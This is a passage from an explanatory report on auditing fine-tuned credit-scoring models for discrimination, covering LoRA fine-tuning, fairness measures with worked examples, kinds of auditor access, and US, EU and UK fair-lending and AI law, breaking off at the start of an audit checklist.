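# Auditing fine-tuned models for discrimination: methods and the access auditors need

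## The model, the decision and the kinds of access

A discrimination audit examines whether a decision system treats people worse because of race, sex, religion or another legally protected characteristic, or burdens one protected group more than another without good reason. US lenders began to automate loan decisions decades ago, mostly with fairly simple statistical scorecards. Some now start with a large general-purpose model, called the base model, which its developer trained on text or bank transactions, and train it further on their own loans to predict who will default. This further training is called fine-tuning, and the result is a fine-tuned model.

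A fine-tuned lending model can pick up bias from its base model, which may carry associations from data the lender never saw, and from the lender's own loan records, which may reflect years of unequal decisions. How much an auditor can find out about either source depends on the access the lender gives, which can range from a web form to the model itself.

### From a general model to a loan decision

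A neural network computes an output from an input using millions or billions of adjustable numbers called weights. A language model outputs a probability for every possible next token, which is a word or part of a word. To fine-tune such a model for credit decisions, a lender needs past loans with known outcomes. Each loan becomes a training example, with the application as the input and the outcome, repaid or defaulted, as the label. For each example in turn, the training program runs the model, measures how far its output is from the label, and adjusts the weights slightly to reduce the error.

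In an early demonstration, *Empowering Many, Biasing a Few*, Feng, Dai and colleagues (2023) rewrote rows of credit data as sentences, such as "The purpose is car (new). The state of credit amount is 2366." They then trained Llama 2-chat, an open model from Meta, to answer a question about a borrower with "good" or "bad", using some 45,000 examples from credit scoring, fraud detection and related tasks.

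Full fine-tuning changes every weight. For a model with billions of them this takes a great deal of memory and leaves the lender with a complete new copy for each task. Feng and colleagues used a cheaper method, low-rank adaptation or LoRA, which leaves the base weights alone and trains a small set of additional ones, the adapter. A network's weights come in large tables, or matrices. For a matrix W₀ with m rows and n columns, LoRA trains two thin matrices: B, with m rows and r columns, and A, with r rows and n columns, where r is a small number such as 8. The adapted layer then uses

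W = W₀ + (α/r) · BA,

where α is a constant that sets how strongly the adapter counts. The number of trainable weights per layer falls from mn to r(m + n), which, as *Reasoning Supervision and Capability Retention in LoRA Domain Adaptation* (2026) points out, is what makes fine-tuning feasible on modest hardware. *Large Language Models for Credit Risk*, a chapter of an online textbook, works through a typical case. With m and n both 4,096 and r = 8, the adapter has 65,536 weights against about 16.8 million in the full matrix, a 256th as many.

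Training starts with B at zero, so the adapted model initially matches the base model exactly, and the product BA contains everything that fine-tuning changes. An auditor can therefore compare the adapted model with the base model by switching the adapter off, unless the lender has merged the two into one file. After full fine-tuning, the same comparison requires a separate copy of the base weights.

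An adapter's size is a poor guide to its effect. The one in *FinVector-Market-4B* (2026), a model for structured financial tasks, has 21,233,664 weights, about half a percent of the four billion in its base model. The bank Revolut uses larger adapters, at 2–4% of the weights, on a base model that it trained on 24 billion events from 26 million customer records. *PRAGMA* (Ostroukhov, Mikhailov and colleagues, 2026) tested that base model on predicting default within twelve months, both with an adapter and with its weights frozen and a simple linear model on top. The adapter improved a standard measure of success at picking out the rare defaulters by 10–20%, depending on the size of the base model, so changing so few weights can evidently alter who looks like a bad risk.

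Before a fine-tuned model can be used for loan decisions, somebody has to choose how to word or format the applications and how to get a number out of the model. *FinVector-Market-4B* cites evidence that changing the format alone, without changing the meaning, can shift a language model's scores considerably. To get a number, *Interpreting LLMs as Credit Risk Classifiers* (2025) asked three open models to write down a probability of repayment between 0 and 1. Tripathy and Buckmann (2026), in *Fair outputs, Biased Internals*, a study of simulated mortgage decisions, allowed the model only two answers, approval or denial, and compared the scores it gave them. *Large Language Models for Credit Risk* warns that a token probability of this sort measures how likely the model is to produce a particular word, and becomes an estimate of default only after the lender has checked it against real defaults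 and adjusted it.

A cut-off then turns the model's score into a decision. *Framework for Managing Machine Learning Models in Consumer Credit Underwriting* (2026), which the non-profit FinRegLab wrote after discussions with US banks, gives the example of a lender that approves everyone with a credit score of 700 or more, rejects everyone below 600 and looks further at those in between. Lenders may also add fixed rules or a human reviewer who can overrule the score. The deployed system consists of the model, the input format, the cut-off and any rules and human review. A test of the model alone can miss a bias that the reviewer adds, or report one that a rule cancels.

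### Models that decide and models that supply features

A general model can make the lending decision itself, or it can supply features to a conventional scorecard. In the first case, the model takes in the application, and its output is compared with a cut-off to decide the outcome. In the second, the model reads material that a scorecard cannot use directly, such as an applicant's written explanation or a year of card payments, and turns it into a list of numbers. A logistic regression or a set of decision trees then combines those numbers with income, debts and other standard inputs to produce the score.

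Feature extraction is the more common proposal in lending. Tripathy and Buckmann let a language model approve or deny loans in their own experiment, but they note that such models are not standard as stand-alone credit models and usually perform worse than established methods on tabular data. They also note that several researchers propose hybrids. FinRegLab reported in April 2026 that banks did not widely use generative AI for underwriting, because they doubted they could manage the risks.

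Banks have gone further with models that they train on transactions. *Your Spending Needs Attention* (Braithwaite, Cavalcanti and colleagues, 2025) describes nuFormer, which the Latin American bank Nubank first trained to predict the next token in customers' transaction histories and then fine-tuned with LoRA on labelled defaults. Nubank trains it jointly with a second network that reads ordinary tabular features, so it is hard to separate extracting features from deciding. The bank deployed the model for every customer in one of its markets, and in June 2026 it described the model as the centre of an AI strategy that includes credit decisions (Nubank, 2026). In the United States, the lender Affirm uses a transformer (the type of network behind language models) to underwrite purchases at live checkouts, according to *Affirm Rebuilds Underwriting to Approve Borrowers a Credit Score Can’t See*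 (PYMNTS, 2026).

The arrangement determines where an auditor has to look. *Large Language Models for Credit Risk* describes a typical hybrid in which a language model supplies 384 or 768 numbers per applicant to a set of decision trees. The auditor can see which numbers the trees rely on, but they are unlabelled, and any of them could be a proxy. A proxy is an input that carries information about a protected characteristic without naming it, as a postcode can for race.

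If a lender uses a general model for tabular data without fine-tuning it, an auditor who inspects only the weights will find nothing specific to that lender. The model takes in a table of past loans and their outcomes along with the new applications, and predicts from both in one pass. Its weights stay fixed, so everything specific to the lender is in the table of past loans. In *Tabular Foundation Models for Credit Risk Prediction*, Baesens, Goethals and colleagues (2026) tested 33 methods on 14 datasets of loan defaults. Gradient-boosted trees had long been the leading method, but two recent general models, TabPFN-3 and TabICLv2, did best on average without any fine-tuning. Their gains were largest when there were few loans or defaults.

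### An example lender and four measures

An invented lender makes unsecured personal loans. It has downloaded an open-weight language model, one whose developer lets anyone copy the weights, and trained a LoRA adapter on its past loans. Its system turns each application into a short text, gets a default probability from the model, approves applicants whose probability is below 20%, and passes borderline cases to a member of staff. Over a year, the lender approves 60% of applicants from group A and 52% from group B, where the groups differ in a protected characteristic such as race.

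The approval gap, which the technical literature also calls the demographic parity gap, is the difference between the two approval rates:

P(approved | A) − P(approved | B) = 0.60 − 0.52 = 0.08, or 8 points.

The approval ratio is the lower rate divided by the higher, here 0.52 / 0.60 = 0.87. Under the four-fifths rule, a rule of thumb from US employment practice, a ratio below 0.80 is a warning sign, so the example lender passes. Such thresholds are conventions, and the same lender fails under the one used by Feng and colleagues, who flag any ratio more than 0.1 away from 1.

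Neither figure takes account of who would have paid the money back. The equal opportunity gap does, by comparing approval rates only among applicants who would repay:

P(approved | would repay, A) − P(approved | would repay, B).

Calibration is a property of the score. A score is calibrated for groups A and B if, within each group, a share s of the applicants to whom the model gives a default probability of s actually default.

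These measures can disagree about the same lender. Suppose there are 1,000 applicants in each group, no human reviewer, and a model that scores everyone it approves at a 10% risk of default and everyone it refuses at 50%. In each group, nine in ten approved borrowers repay. The two cases in the table differ only in how many of the refused applicants would have repaid.

| | Case 1, group A | Case 1, group B | Case 2, group A | Case 2, group B |
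|---|---|---|---|---|
| Approved | 600 | 520 | 600 | 520 |
| Approved and repaid | 540 | 468 | 540 | 468 |
| Refused, would have repaid | 200 | 240 | 210 | 182 |
| All who would repay | 740 | 708 | 750 | 650 |
| Approval rate among those who would repay | 73.0% | 66.1% | 72.0% | 72.0% |
| Default rate among the refused | 50.0% | 50.0% | 47.5% | 62.1% |

The approval gap is 8 percentage points in both cases. In case 1, the score is calibrated for both groups, but a reliable borrower from group B is 6.9 percentage points less likely to get a loan than one from group A. In case 2, reliable borrowers have the same chance in both groups, but the score is not calibrated. A predicted risk of 50% is far too low for refused applicants from group B and slightly too high for those from group A.

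An identity explains the conflict. In any group, the approval rate among those who would repay equals the overall approval rate times the repayment rate among the approved, divided by the share of all applicants who would repay. For group A in case 2 that is 0.60 × 0.90 / 0.75 = 0.72, and for group B it is 0.52 × 0.90 / 0.65 = 0.72. If approved borrowers repay at the same rate in both groups, the equal opportunity gap is zero only when the groups' approval rates are in the same ratio as their shares of applicants who would repay. If those shares differ, equal approval rates would create a gap. So an auditor has to state which measure the audit uses before a verdict of "fair" means much.

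The lender's records would be the same in both cases, because nobody observes whether a refused applicant would have repaid the loan. Any figure for the equal opportunity gap among all applicants therefore depends partly on an estimate.

Balanced data doesn't guarantee a fair model either. Feng and colleagues found that the ratio of favourable outcomes between sexes and between age groups was close to 1 in three datasets. When they gave GPT-4 one of these datasets, on card fraud, the model's true positive and false positive rates differed between women and men by 0.273 on average.

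Lawyers classify discrimination differently. Disparate treatment means treating a person differently because of a protected characteristic. FinRegLab notes that US fair lending law has historically covered this even when nobody acted out of hostility. If the example lender's prompt stated each applicant's sex and the model rated women lower because of it, that would be disparate treatment.

A neutral rule has a disparate impact if it burdens one group more and either serves no legitimate business need or serves one that the lender could reasonably meet in a less harmful way. A complaint of disparate impact begins with a figure such as an 8-point approval gap, although US federal regulators have moved to drop the concept from credit law.

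### What an auditor can see, and who the auditor is

*Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Ezell and colleagues, 2024) adapts its terms for access from software testing. An auditor with black-box access can only submit inputs and see outputs. At the example lender, the auditor submits an invented application and sees "approved" or "refused".

With grey-box access, the auditor also sees some internal quantity, such as the 19% default probability behind a loan approval. This can reveal that one of two approved applicants was only just below the cut-off.

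White-box access gives the auditor the weights, which here means the adapter file and the exact version of the base model. The auditor can run the model, train it further, and read its activations, the numbers the network computes between input and output. Casper and colleagues also describe a near equivalent, in which the auditor can run any analysis on the weights but cannot copy them. If the base model is open-weight, anyone can already inspect most of the example lender's model, and only the adapter is secret.

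Outside-the-box access covers the material around the model, such as training data, code, documentation, internal test results and conversations with staff. At the example lender, the most obvious item is the table of past loans it used to train the adapter.

One of these kinds of access can't always substitute for another. An auditor who has every document but cannot query the model cannot test a single application. Even full access to the weights does not show how the lender chose and labelled its loans. Auditors need to request decision records separately, because querying a model does not show who actually applied. These records contain individual past applications with the model's output, the decision and any repayment outcome. How much access an audit needs is disputed.

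Access also depends on who the auditor is. An internal auditor can in principle see everything, but is employed by the lender. FinRegLab describes internal audit as a bank's third line of defence, behind the business staff who are responsible for a model and the risk and compliance staff who validate it. A contracted auditor is an outsider whom the lender hires, and the contract sets the scope of the work. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (Cen and Alur, 2024) calls this an external auditor, and groups everyone whom the audited organisation neither employs nor hires together as third parties, including regulators and journalists. For questions of access, it helps to divide third parties into regulatory and independent auditors. A regulatory auditor acts for a public authority and may have legal power to demand records. An independent auditor, such as a journalist, an academic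 or a non-profit, usually has to start with what an ordinary loan applicant can see.

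## What the law counts as discrimination and who can demand access

Before requesting anything from a lender, an auditor has to determine which legal question the audit will answer and what obliges the lender to cooperate. In some jurisdictions, the example lender can be required to justify its model because of the 8-point approval gap. Under the federal regulator's current reading of the main US credit statute, the gap is lawful unless someone intended it.

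### The US rule that removed the effects test

The Equal Credit Opportunity Act (ECOA) of 1974 at first barred lenders from discriminating by sex or marital status. In 1976 Congress added race, colour, religion, national origin and age, along with income from public assistance and the exercise of consumer credit rights. From 1977, Regulation B, which implements the act, recognised an "effects test", the credit-law name for disparate impact.

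The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), which now administers Regulation B, removed that test in a rule of 22 April 2026, which took effect on 21 July. Under the new text, in the CFPB's *Equal Credit Opportunity Act (Regulation B)* (2026), a neutral criterion is unlawful only if it is a proxy "designed or applied with the intention of advantaging or disadvantaging individuals" because of a protected characteristic. The rule is part of a wider federal programme. *CFPB Guts Core Equal Credit Opportunity Act Protections*, a critical commentary from the National Consumer Law Center, notes that an executive order of April 2025 directed agencies to drop disparate impact from guidance, regulation and enforcement.

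The Bureau argues mainly from the wording of ECOA. The Supreme Court has accepted disparate-impact claims under employment and housing statutes, relying on phrases about consequences. Employers may not "otherwise adversely affect" a worker's status, and sellers may not "otherwise make unavailable" a home. ECOA has no such phrase. It forbids lenders to discriminate "on the basis of" race, sex and other protected characteristics, which the Bureau does not read as a reference to effects. The Federal Reserve Board, which wrote the original regulation, had relied on congressional committee reports, but the Bureau holds that these cannot make up for the missing wording.

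Opponents read the same words as covering disparate impact. The National Fair Housing Alliance's *Complaint for Declaratory and Injunctive Relief* (2026) traces "on the basis of" to *Griggs v. Duke Power*, the 1971 employment case in which the Supreme Court first recognised disparate impact. A 1976 Senate report named that case as a guide to applying the Equal Credit Opportunity Act (ECOA). In 1995 and 1997, Congress declined to pass bills that would have limited the act to intentional discrimination.

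The dispute over ECOA depends largely on how it compares with section 805 of the Fair Housing Act, which forbids discrimination in home lending. Like ECOA's, section 805's main prohibition does not mention effects, but the Supreme Court held in *Inclusive Communities* (2015) that the section covers disparate impact. The CFPB answers that section 805 also exempts property appraisers who consider factors other than race or sex. It argues that this exemption would be pointless if only intentional discrimination were unlawful, so Congress must have had effects in mind. ECOA's exemptions, by contrast, all protect conduct that would otherwise be disparate treatment, such as asking about marital status. The distinction is real, but the Bureau itself notes that the Court barely explained its reading of section 805, so a judge could go either way. Lower courts have given little guidance. By the Bureau's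 count, two federal appeals courts have assumed without deciding that ECOA covers disparate impact, and two have held, with little analysis, that it does. The Supreme Court later vacated one of those last two decisions on other grounds.

The two sides also disagree about what the effects test did in practice. The Bureau is concerned that lenders who fear liability will adjust their policies to balance outcomes by race, which it considers constitutionally suspect, and will avoid new methods that might widen access to credit. It adds that the test may burden developers of AI models. The National Fair Housing Alliance replies that the Bureau found no example of racial balancing in five decades. It says the test instead led lenders to change practices such as their treatment of non-taxable income, and argues that removing a needless barrier takes nothing from other borrowers. It is also concerned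 that a modeller's choice of data can carry earlier discrimination into an automated model's decisions.

Two lawsuits challenge the rule. The Alliance sued in Washington on 27 May 2026 with another non-profit and two firms, BLDS and SolasAI, that test lenders' models for discrimination and report losing work because of the rule. According to Consumer Finance Monitor (2026), the plaintiffs did not ask the judge to suspend the rule during the case, and written arguments run until 12 January 2027. The National Urban League and a Massachusetts association of community development corporations filed the second case in Massachusetts on 29 October (Rouzer, *Trump Administration Sued Over Rollback of Fair Lending Protections*, 2026). The law firm Greenberg Traurig considers it unclear whether courts will accept the Bureau's reading (*CFPB Final Rule Revises ECOA Framework, Narrows Disparate Impact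 and Discouragement Standards*, 2026). Consumer Finance Monitor expects the Washington case to reach the Supreme Court, whose majority may well agree with the Bureau.

### Housing law, state law and private claims

The Bureau's rule does not change the Fair Housing Act. No agency can abolish disparate-impact liability under that act by regulation, because the Supreme Court based it on the statute itself. The act covers mortgages and also loans to buy, build, improve or repair a home. It does not cover most of the example lender's unsecured loans, but it may cover one that pays for a new roof.

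Under *Inclusive Communities*, a plaintiff in a housing case must identify the policy that causes a disparity, not just show that the disparity exists. An auditor of a fine-tuned model therefore has to trace the 8-point gap to something the lender chose, such as the 20% cut-off, a field in the application text or the use of this model at all.

Several states have their own disparate-impact rules. In July 2025 the Massachusetts attorney general reached a $2.5 million settlement with Earnest, a student lender. The state alleged that Earnest's underwriting model used the average default rate of an applicant's college, that this disadvantaged Black and Hispanic applicants, and that the company had failed to test its models for such effects. The settlement requires Earnest to do this testing. A lender that operates nationally therefore has reason to measure disparate impact regardless of what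 the CFPB enforces.

Borrowers can also sue under ECOA and ask a court to reject the Bureau's reading, because the Supreme Court ruled in 2024 that judges must interpret statutes for themselves. But ECOA protects a lender that followed an official regulation in good faith, even if a court later strikes it down.

### What a US audit has to show

To support a claim under ECOA, an audit now needs evidence of disparate treatment. The evidence is strong if the example lender's prompt includes the applicant's sex, or if the system approves an application but refuses it after the auditor changes only a signal of race. A gap in approval rates is a reason to look further and may also support a claim of disparate treatment, but how much it can support one is unsettled. Industry groups asked the CFPB to declare that statistical imbalances alone cannot prove disparate treatment, and the Bureau left the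 question to the courts.

Intent is hard to apply to a fine-tuned model. Someone who designs a scorecard chooses its inputs and may pick postcodes because of who lives there, but no member of staff decides during fine-tuning that a turn of phrase should stand in for national origin. The new wording probably does not cover a proxy that the model picked up unnoticed. It is less clear whether the wording applies if the lender discovers the proxy and keeps using the model. In constitutional cases, the Supreme Court distinguishes acting because of an effect on a group from acting in spite of it, and a lender would presumably rely on that distinction. A plaintiff would answer that the rule also covers proxies "applied" with intent. Either way, the auditor needs to know who saw which test results and when, and cannot learn this by querying the model.

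The rule may also make lenders wary of testing. The National Fair Housing Alliance cites comments from the Consumer Bankers Association and the US Chamber of Commerce as signs that lenders may stop looking for disparate impacts because they fear the CFPB would treat any correction as disparate treatment. Some lenders asked the CFPB to confirm that they could still estimate the make-up of their applicant pool to check their own compliance. The Bureau declined, saying that adequate guidance would be too detailed for a regulation.

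Their question matters because Regulation B generally bars lenders from asking about race or sex on applications for credit other than mortgages. The example lender probably has no record of either, so its auditor would have to estimate them from other information. Under ECOA, a lender that tests itself and corrects the likely violations it finds can keep the results from regulators and plaintiffs, but only if the test creates new data, as a paired-application test does. Statistics drawn from existing loan files don't get this protection, so a lender's lawyers may prefer one method to another for reasons unrelated to accuracy.

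Federal bank examiners can demand much more than they currently look for. They have statutory power to examine a bank's affairs, which in principle includes its decision records, model files and internal tests. The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency, which supervises national banks, told its examiners in July 2025 to stop examining for disparate impact, and the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation followed in August. Cooley's *CFPB Finalizes Significant Changes to Regulation B* (2026) counts the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau's rule among these moves to curb fair-lending supervision. Examiners still review disparate treatment, and their access has not shrunk. In April 2026 the two agencies and the Federal Reserve replaced their 2011 guidance on how banks should validate models. The new version excludes generative AI, and a bank that fine-tunes a language model to output a default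 probability may have to ask whether that exclusion applies.

### Credit scoring under the EU AI Act

In the European Union, equality law defines discrimination, and the AI Act of 2024 adds duties for those who build and use certain AI systems. EU directives forbid direct and indirect discrimination based on race or sex in the supply of services, including credit. An applicant can show indirect discrimination without proving intent. If the applicant establishes facts that suggest it, which can include statistics, the lender must prove that its rule is an appropriate and necessary way to pursue a legitimate aim. An 8-point gap can therefore support a claim of indirect discrimination in the EU, but no longer can under Regulation B.

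The AI Act classes a system that evaluates people's creditworthiness or sets their credit score as high-risk, with an exception for detecting financial fraud. It places most duties on the provider, who develops the system or has it developed and puts it into service under its own name, and fewer on the deployer, who uses it. The example lender is both, because it turned another developer's general tool, the base model, into a credit system that it uses itself. The act covers providers wherever they are established if they place systems on the EU market or put them into service there, according to the text reproduced in the law firm Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026).

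As provider, the lender must examine its training data for biases that could lead to unlawful discrimination and take steps to prevent them. It must also write technical documentation, keep automatic logs and make human oversight possible. As deployer, it must assess the system's effect on fundamental rights before first using it. The act lets providers of credit-scoring systems certify their own compliance, so no outside body has to approve any of this.

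These duties were due to apply from 2 August 2026. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), which amends the act, moved them to 2 December 2027, mainly because technical standards and national authorities were not ready. The duties will apply to systems already in service by then only once their design changes significantly. The text does not settle whether a lender makes such a change when it trains a new adapter each year on another year of loans.

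### Using sensitive data to look for bias

An auditor cannot measure a gap between ethnic groups without some information on ethnicity. EU data protection law generally forbids processing "special categories" of personal data, which include ethnic origin, religion, health and sexual orientation. Sex and age are not on the list, so a lender can compare women with men under the ordinary rules on personal data.

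The AI Act originally allowed providers of high-risk systems to process special categories of personal data when they needed to do so to find and correct bias. The 2026 regulation moved this permission to a new Article 4a and extended it to deployers of high-risk systems and to providers and deployers of other systems and models. The permission is meant to be available before the high-risk duties begin, so that providers can prepare. It does not require deployers, or providers of other systems, to look for bias.

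The European Union attaches conditions to every use:

- The processing is strictly necessary, and other data, including synthetic or anonymised data, would not do the job.
- The lender limits re-use of the data and protects it with up-to-date security, including pseudonymisation, which replaces names with codes.
- Only authorised people under a duty of confidentiality have access, and the lender documents that access.
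- No other party receives or accesses the data.
- The lender deletes the data once it has corrected the bias or the retention period ends, whichever comes first.
- Its processing records explain why it needed the data.

The ban on access by other parties makes outside audits harder. An internal auditor at the example lender could compare approval rates by ethnic origin directly. If a contracted auditor counts as another party, the lender is not allowed to share the ethnic origin data and would have to run the comparison itself and supply the totals. The lender might argue that a contractor working under its instructions is not another party, but Article 4a does not define the term. Deletion may also leave a later auditor who doubts the first result with no data to check it.

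### Which EU authorities can obtain what

The AI Act gives public authorities rights of access, which are stronger for some material than for other material. The main authority is the market surveillance authority, the national body that checks whether products comply. For regulated financial institutions, this is normally their financial supervisor.

| Material | Who can obtain it | Condition |
|---|---|---|
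| Technical documentation and training, validation and test data | Market surveillance authority | It needs them for its tasks; access can be remote |
| Source code | Market surveillance authority | It gives reasons, needs the code to assess compliance, and has exhausted tests based on documents and data or found them insufficient |
| Documentation kept under the act | Authorities that protect fundamental rights, such as equality bodies | They need it for their mandate and request it through the market surveillance authority |
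| A technical test of the system | The same authorities, through the market surveillance authority | The documentation is not enough to establish an infringement |

The European Union's 2026 amendments created the route through the market surveillance authority. That authority must respond without undue delay, and equality bodies and data protection authorities keep any power they have under other laws to approach the lender directly.

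Neither the data provision nor the source-code provision mentions the model's weights. At the example lender, the source code is the program that runs training and scoring, while what the model has learned about borrowers is in the adapter. An authority might obtain the adapter under its general powers over products, which cover technical information and embedded software, but a lender could contest that. The act expressly provides for access to trained models and their parameters when an outside certification body assesses a system, but credit scoring does not go through such a body. Authorities will also have little use for these powers until December 2027, because the rules that classify systems as high-risk do not apply until then.

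### Credit scores as automated decisions

Applicants have had rights over automated decisions for longer, under Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation. It restricts decisions that rest solely on automated processing and have legal or similarly significant effects. A lender may make them only if a contract requires it, the law authorises it or the applicant explicitly consents. If the lender relies on a contract or consent, the applicant can ask for human intervention and contest the result.

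In December 2023 the EU's Court of Justice ruled that calculating a credit score is itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. After a lender refused a woman credit, she asked SCHUFA, Germany's largest credit agency, for the information behind her score. SCHUFA gave her the score and a general outline of its method but withheld the details as a trade secret. It argued that it only calculated the probability that a person would repay, and that banks made the decisions. The court reasoned that if calculating the score did not count as a decision, the applicant would have no way to get an explanation, because the bank could not explain the score and the agency would not have to.

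The ruling matters most where one company supplies a score and another grants the loan, but it is also relevant to human review. If the example lender's records show that staff almost always follow the model in borderline cases, the lender will find it hard to argue that a person made those decisions. An auditor can check this by counting how often reviewers depart from the model's output, if the lender provides records of both the output and the reviewer's decision.

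A refused applicant can also demand meaningful information about the logic of an automated decision. The same court addressed the limits of this right in 2025, in a case about Dun & Bradstreet Austria. The information concerns one person's case, so it will not show a gap between groups.

The EU's new consumer credit directive, which member states had to apply from 20 November 2026, bars lenders from using special categories of data to assess creditworthiness for personal loans like the example lender's. A lender may therefore hold data on ethnic origin to test a model under Article 4a but may not feed it to the model for a loan decision. An auditor should check that data held for testing is not used in loan decisions.

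### Two American attempts to require audits

New York City has required bias audits of hiring tools since 2023. Under Local Law 144, an employer that uses software to score or screen candidates must have an independent auditor examine it no more than a year before use and publish a summary of the audit. The auditor needs only the outcomes and each candidate's sex, race and ethnicity. For a tool that selects people, the auditor calculates the equivalent of the approval ratio, dividing each group's selection rate by that of the most-selected group. For a tool that produces scores, the auditor compares the share of each group that scores above the median. The data usually come from past use of the tool, but the auditor may use test data if there is too little history.

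For the example lender, an audit of this kind would report only the ratio of 0.87 from the previous section. Local Law 144 sets no minimum ratio, and the auditor does not have to examine the weights, the training data or the reasons for a gap. An employer could publish a ratio of 0.5 and still comply, though anyone suing under other laws could use that ratio as evidence.

Compliance has been hard to establish even at this modest level. In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller published a review of the city's enforcement. The responsible department had received two complaints in two years. It had checked 32 companies and found one case of non-compliance, while the Comptroller's staff found at least 17 potential cases among the same companies. Compliance is hard to check partly because each employer decides for itself whether its software plays a large enough part in hiring to fall under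 the law. An outsider who finds no published audit cannot tell whether the employer broke the law or was not covered by it.

Colorado's AI Act of 2024 was broader, covering lending as well as employment, housing and other important decisions. It would have required companies to take reasonable care to prevent algorithmic discrimination, assess their systems every year and give those assessments to the attorney general on request. The legislature postponed the start from February to June 2026, then replaced the act in May 2026, before it took effect. The replacement, due to start on 1 January 2027, mainly requires companies to tell people about automated decisions, explain unfavourable ones and offer human review. It drops the duty of care and the yearly assessments, so auditors can no longer count on Colorado law to make lenders produce them.

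### The UK's route to an outside audit

British law also covers unintended effects. The Equality Act 2010 forbids indirect discrimination in services, including credit, unless the provider can show that its practice is a proportionate means of achieving a legitimate aim. British data protection law lets organisations process data on ethnicity, religion, health and sexual orientation to monitor equality of treatment, subject to safeguards.

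The Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), which regulates consumer lenders, has decided to rely on its existing rules for AI rather than write separate ones. The most relevant is the Consumer Duty of 2023, which requires firms to act in good faith and to monitor whether some groups of customers get worse outcomes than others. One example of a possible breach in the FCA's guidance is an algorithm that embeds or amplifies bias. In January 2026 the House of Commons Treasury Committee criticised the regulators' approach to AI as too passive and asked the FCA for practical guidance by the end of the year.

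The FCA can demand documents and information from any lender it regulates. It can also order a "skilled person" review, in which an outside expert examines the firm at the firm's expense and reports to the FCA. The firm must cooperate with the expert. A model auditor appointed this way could get access that the lender could otherwise refuse.

### Auditors without legal powers

A contracted auditor may be unable to publish what it finds, and independent auditors usually have no right of access. None of the laws described here entitles a university or a newspaper to query a lender's model or obtain its weights.

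Auditors can sometimes work from records that the law makes public. US mortgage lenders must report loan applications, including each applicant's race and sex and the lender's decision, and anyone can download most of that data. No equivalent exists for personal loans. In a lawsuit, a US court can also order a lender to give documents and data to the plaintiff's expert, usually on condition that the expert keeps them confidential.

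In Europe, applicants can pool the records that each has a right to request. In 2018 the German project OpenSCHUFA asked people to request their own credit records and donate them, and journalists analysed more than 2,000. Because the donors were volunteers, they did not represent the population, and their records showed their scores but not the formula used to calculate them.

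## Examining the fine-tuning data and development records

If a lender cooperates, or an authority compels it to, an auditor can get the table of past loans used to fine-tune the adapter and the records of how staff built the model. This outside-the-box access can show where a gap between groups may have come from and what the lender knew about it. An auditor who can also retrain the model can find out whether the lender could have built a fairer one.

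### How fine-tuning changes bias

Fine-tuning adjusts a model to better predict the labels in the fine-tuning data, so its effect on an existing bias depends on whether that bias improves the predictions. Suppose a lender fine-tunes a base model that associates women with unpaid debts. If women in the lender's data repay as often as men, the association causes errors and training tends to weaken it. If they default more often, perhaps because they got worse loan terms in the past, training strengthens it. An association that hardly affects the overall error, such as one about a religion that few applicants mention, may survive unchanged. The data can also add a bias that the base model didn't have.

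Early experiments showed that starting from a fair model does little to keep the fine-tuned model fair. In *Bias Mitigation in Fine-tuning Pre-trained Models for Enhanced Fairness and Efficiency*, Zhang and Zhou (2024) trained a small network to predict high incomes from census data, with a penalty for unequal error rates between men and women. When they fine-tuned its last layer on more records from the same dataset, the sum of the differences in true and false positive rates rose from 0.008 to 0.186. In *Confronting LLMs with Traditional ML*, Liu, Gautam and colleagues (2023) found that fine-tuning GPT-3.5, an older OpenAI model, moderately reduced its gaps between groups but left them larger than those of conventional models.

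Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026) made a broader comparison in *LLMs Are Not a Silver Bullet*, using public data on income, reoffending and credit-card default, with two protected characteristics for each. They compared fine-tuning with in-context learning, which puts a few solved examples (here 16) in the prompt and leaves the model's weights unchanged. Fine-tuning was significantly better in 13 of 18 fairness comparisons (72.2%). It was significantly better in none of the 18 comparisons with conventional models trained using methods that reduce bias.

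The fine-tuning averages include runs in which the researchers first altered the training data to reduce bias, so they don't isolate the effect of fine-tuning on unaltered data. The table shows the results for unaltered data. Each figure is the percentage-point difference between two groups in the rate of favourable predictions.

| Data and characteristic | GPT-4o-mini before training | GPT-4o-mini after fine-tuning | Qwen2.5-7B after fine-tuning |
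|---|---|---|---|
| Income, sex | 26.2 | 16.8 | 20.3 |
| Income, race | 21.3 | 9.3 | 12.2 |
| Reoffending, sex | 23.6 | 22.4 | 13.4 |
| Reoffending, race | 60.8 | 43.2 | 22.9 |
| Card default, sex | 8.7 | 1.3 | 1.6 |
| Card default, age | 1.8 | 5.7 | 2.2 |

Fine-tuning GPT-4o-mini on the card data nearly closed the gap between the sexes but tripled the gap between age groups. An auditor who checked only sex would have concluded that training made the model fairer.

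Some of the base model's associations carry through to the fine-tuned model. *Let's Unlearn Stereotypes Before Decision-Making* (Arzaghi, Dehghanpour Farashah and colleagues, 2025) tested three open models with questions such as "Who often has difficulty paying back their loan?", with "women" and "men" as the possible answers. The models gave the stereotyped answer a probability of 71–81% on average. The researchers trained copies of the models to split the probability about evenly, then fine-tuned both the originals and the copies with LoRA to predict employment, income or credit risk. Gaps between groups were smaller in the copies in 23 of 27 comparisons, though many of the reductions were slight. On a German credit dataset of only 1,000 loans, however, the Llama copy had an approval gap of 11.8 points, against 5.0 for the original. A stereotyped answer to the loan question is therefore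 a reason to test the lending model, but it is weak evidence about the model's decisions.

The training method may matter as well as the data. *Fine-Tuning Strategy, Not Just Data* (Yadav, 2026) studied embedding models, which turn text into lists of numbers and which recruiters use to match CVs to jobs. Two of the models came from the same starting model, but one was trained to tell relevant from irrelevant pairs of documents and the other to reproduce the outputs of a "teacher" model (distillation). Yadav measured how similarly each model represented men's and women's biographies within 28 professions. The similarity was 0.776 for the starting model, 0.764 after the relevance training (no significant change) and 0.599 after distillation, which lowered it in every profession.

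Yadav concludes that distillation increased bias, but the evidence is mixed. When Yadav re-centred the embeddings, a change that should not matter if the effect is real, the difference in bias between the models became unstable and sometimes reversed. In a second test, the distilled model favoured stereotyped sentences about professions by a small margin. Yadav did not measure how either model ranked candidates, and the paper does not specify what data each was trained on. These results are enough reason to ask a lender how it trained its model, but too weak to justify ruling out the use of distillation.

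### What to request and what to test

Bias can enter at several points between the base model and the loan decision. The checklist gives a request and a test for each point. Most tests require each applicant's protected characteristic, either recorded or estimated.

| Where bias can enter | What to request | Test to run |
|---|---|---|
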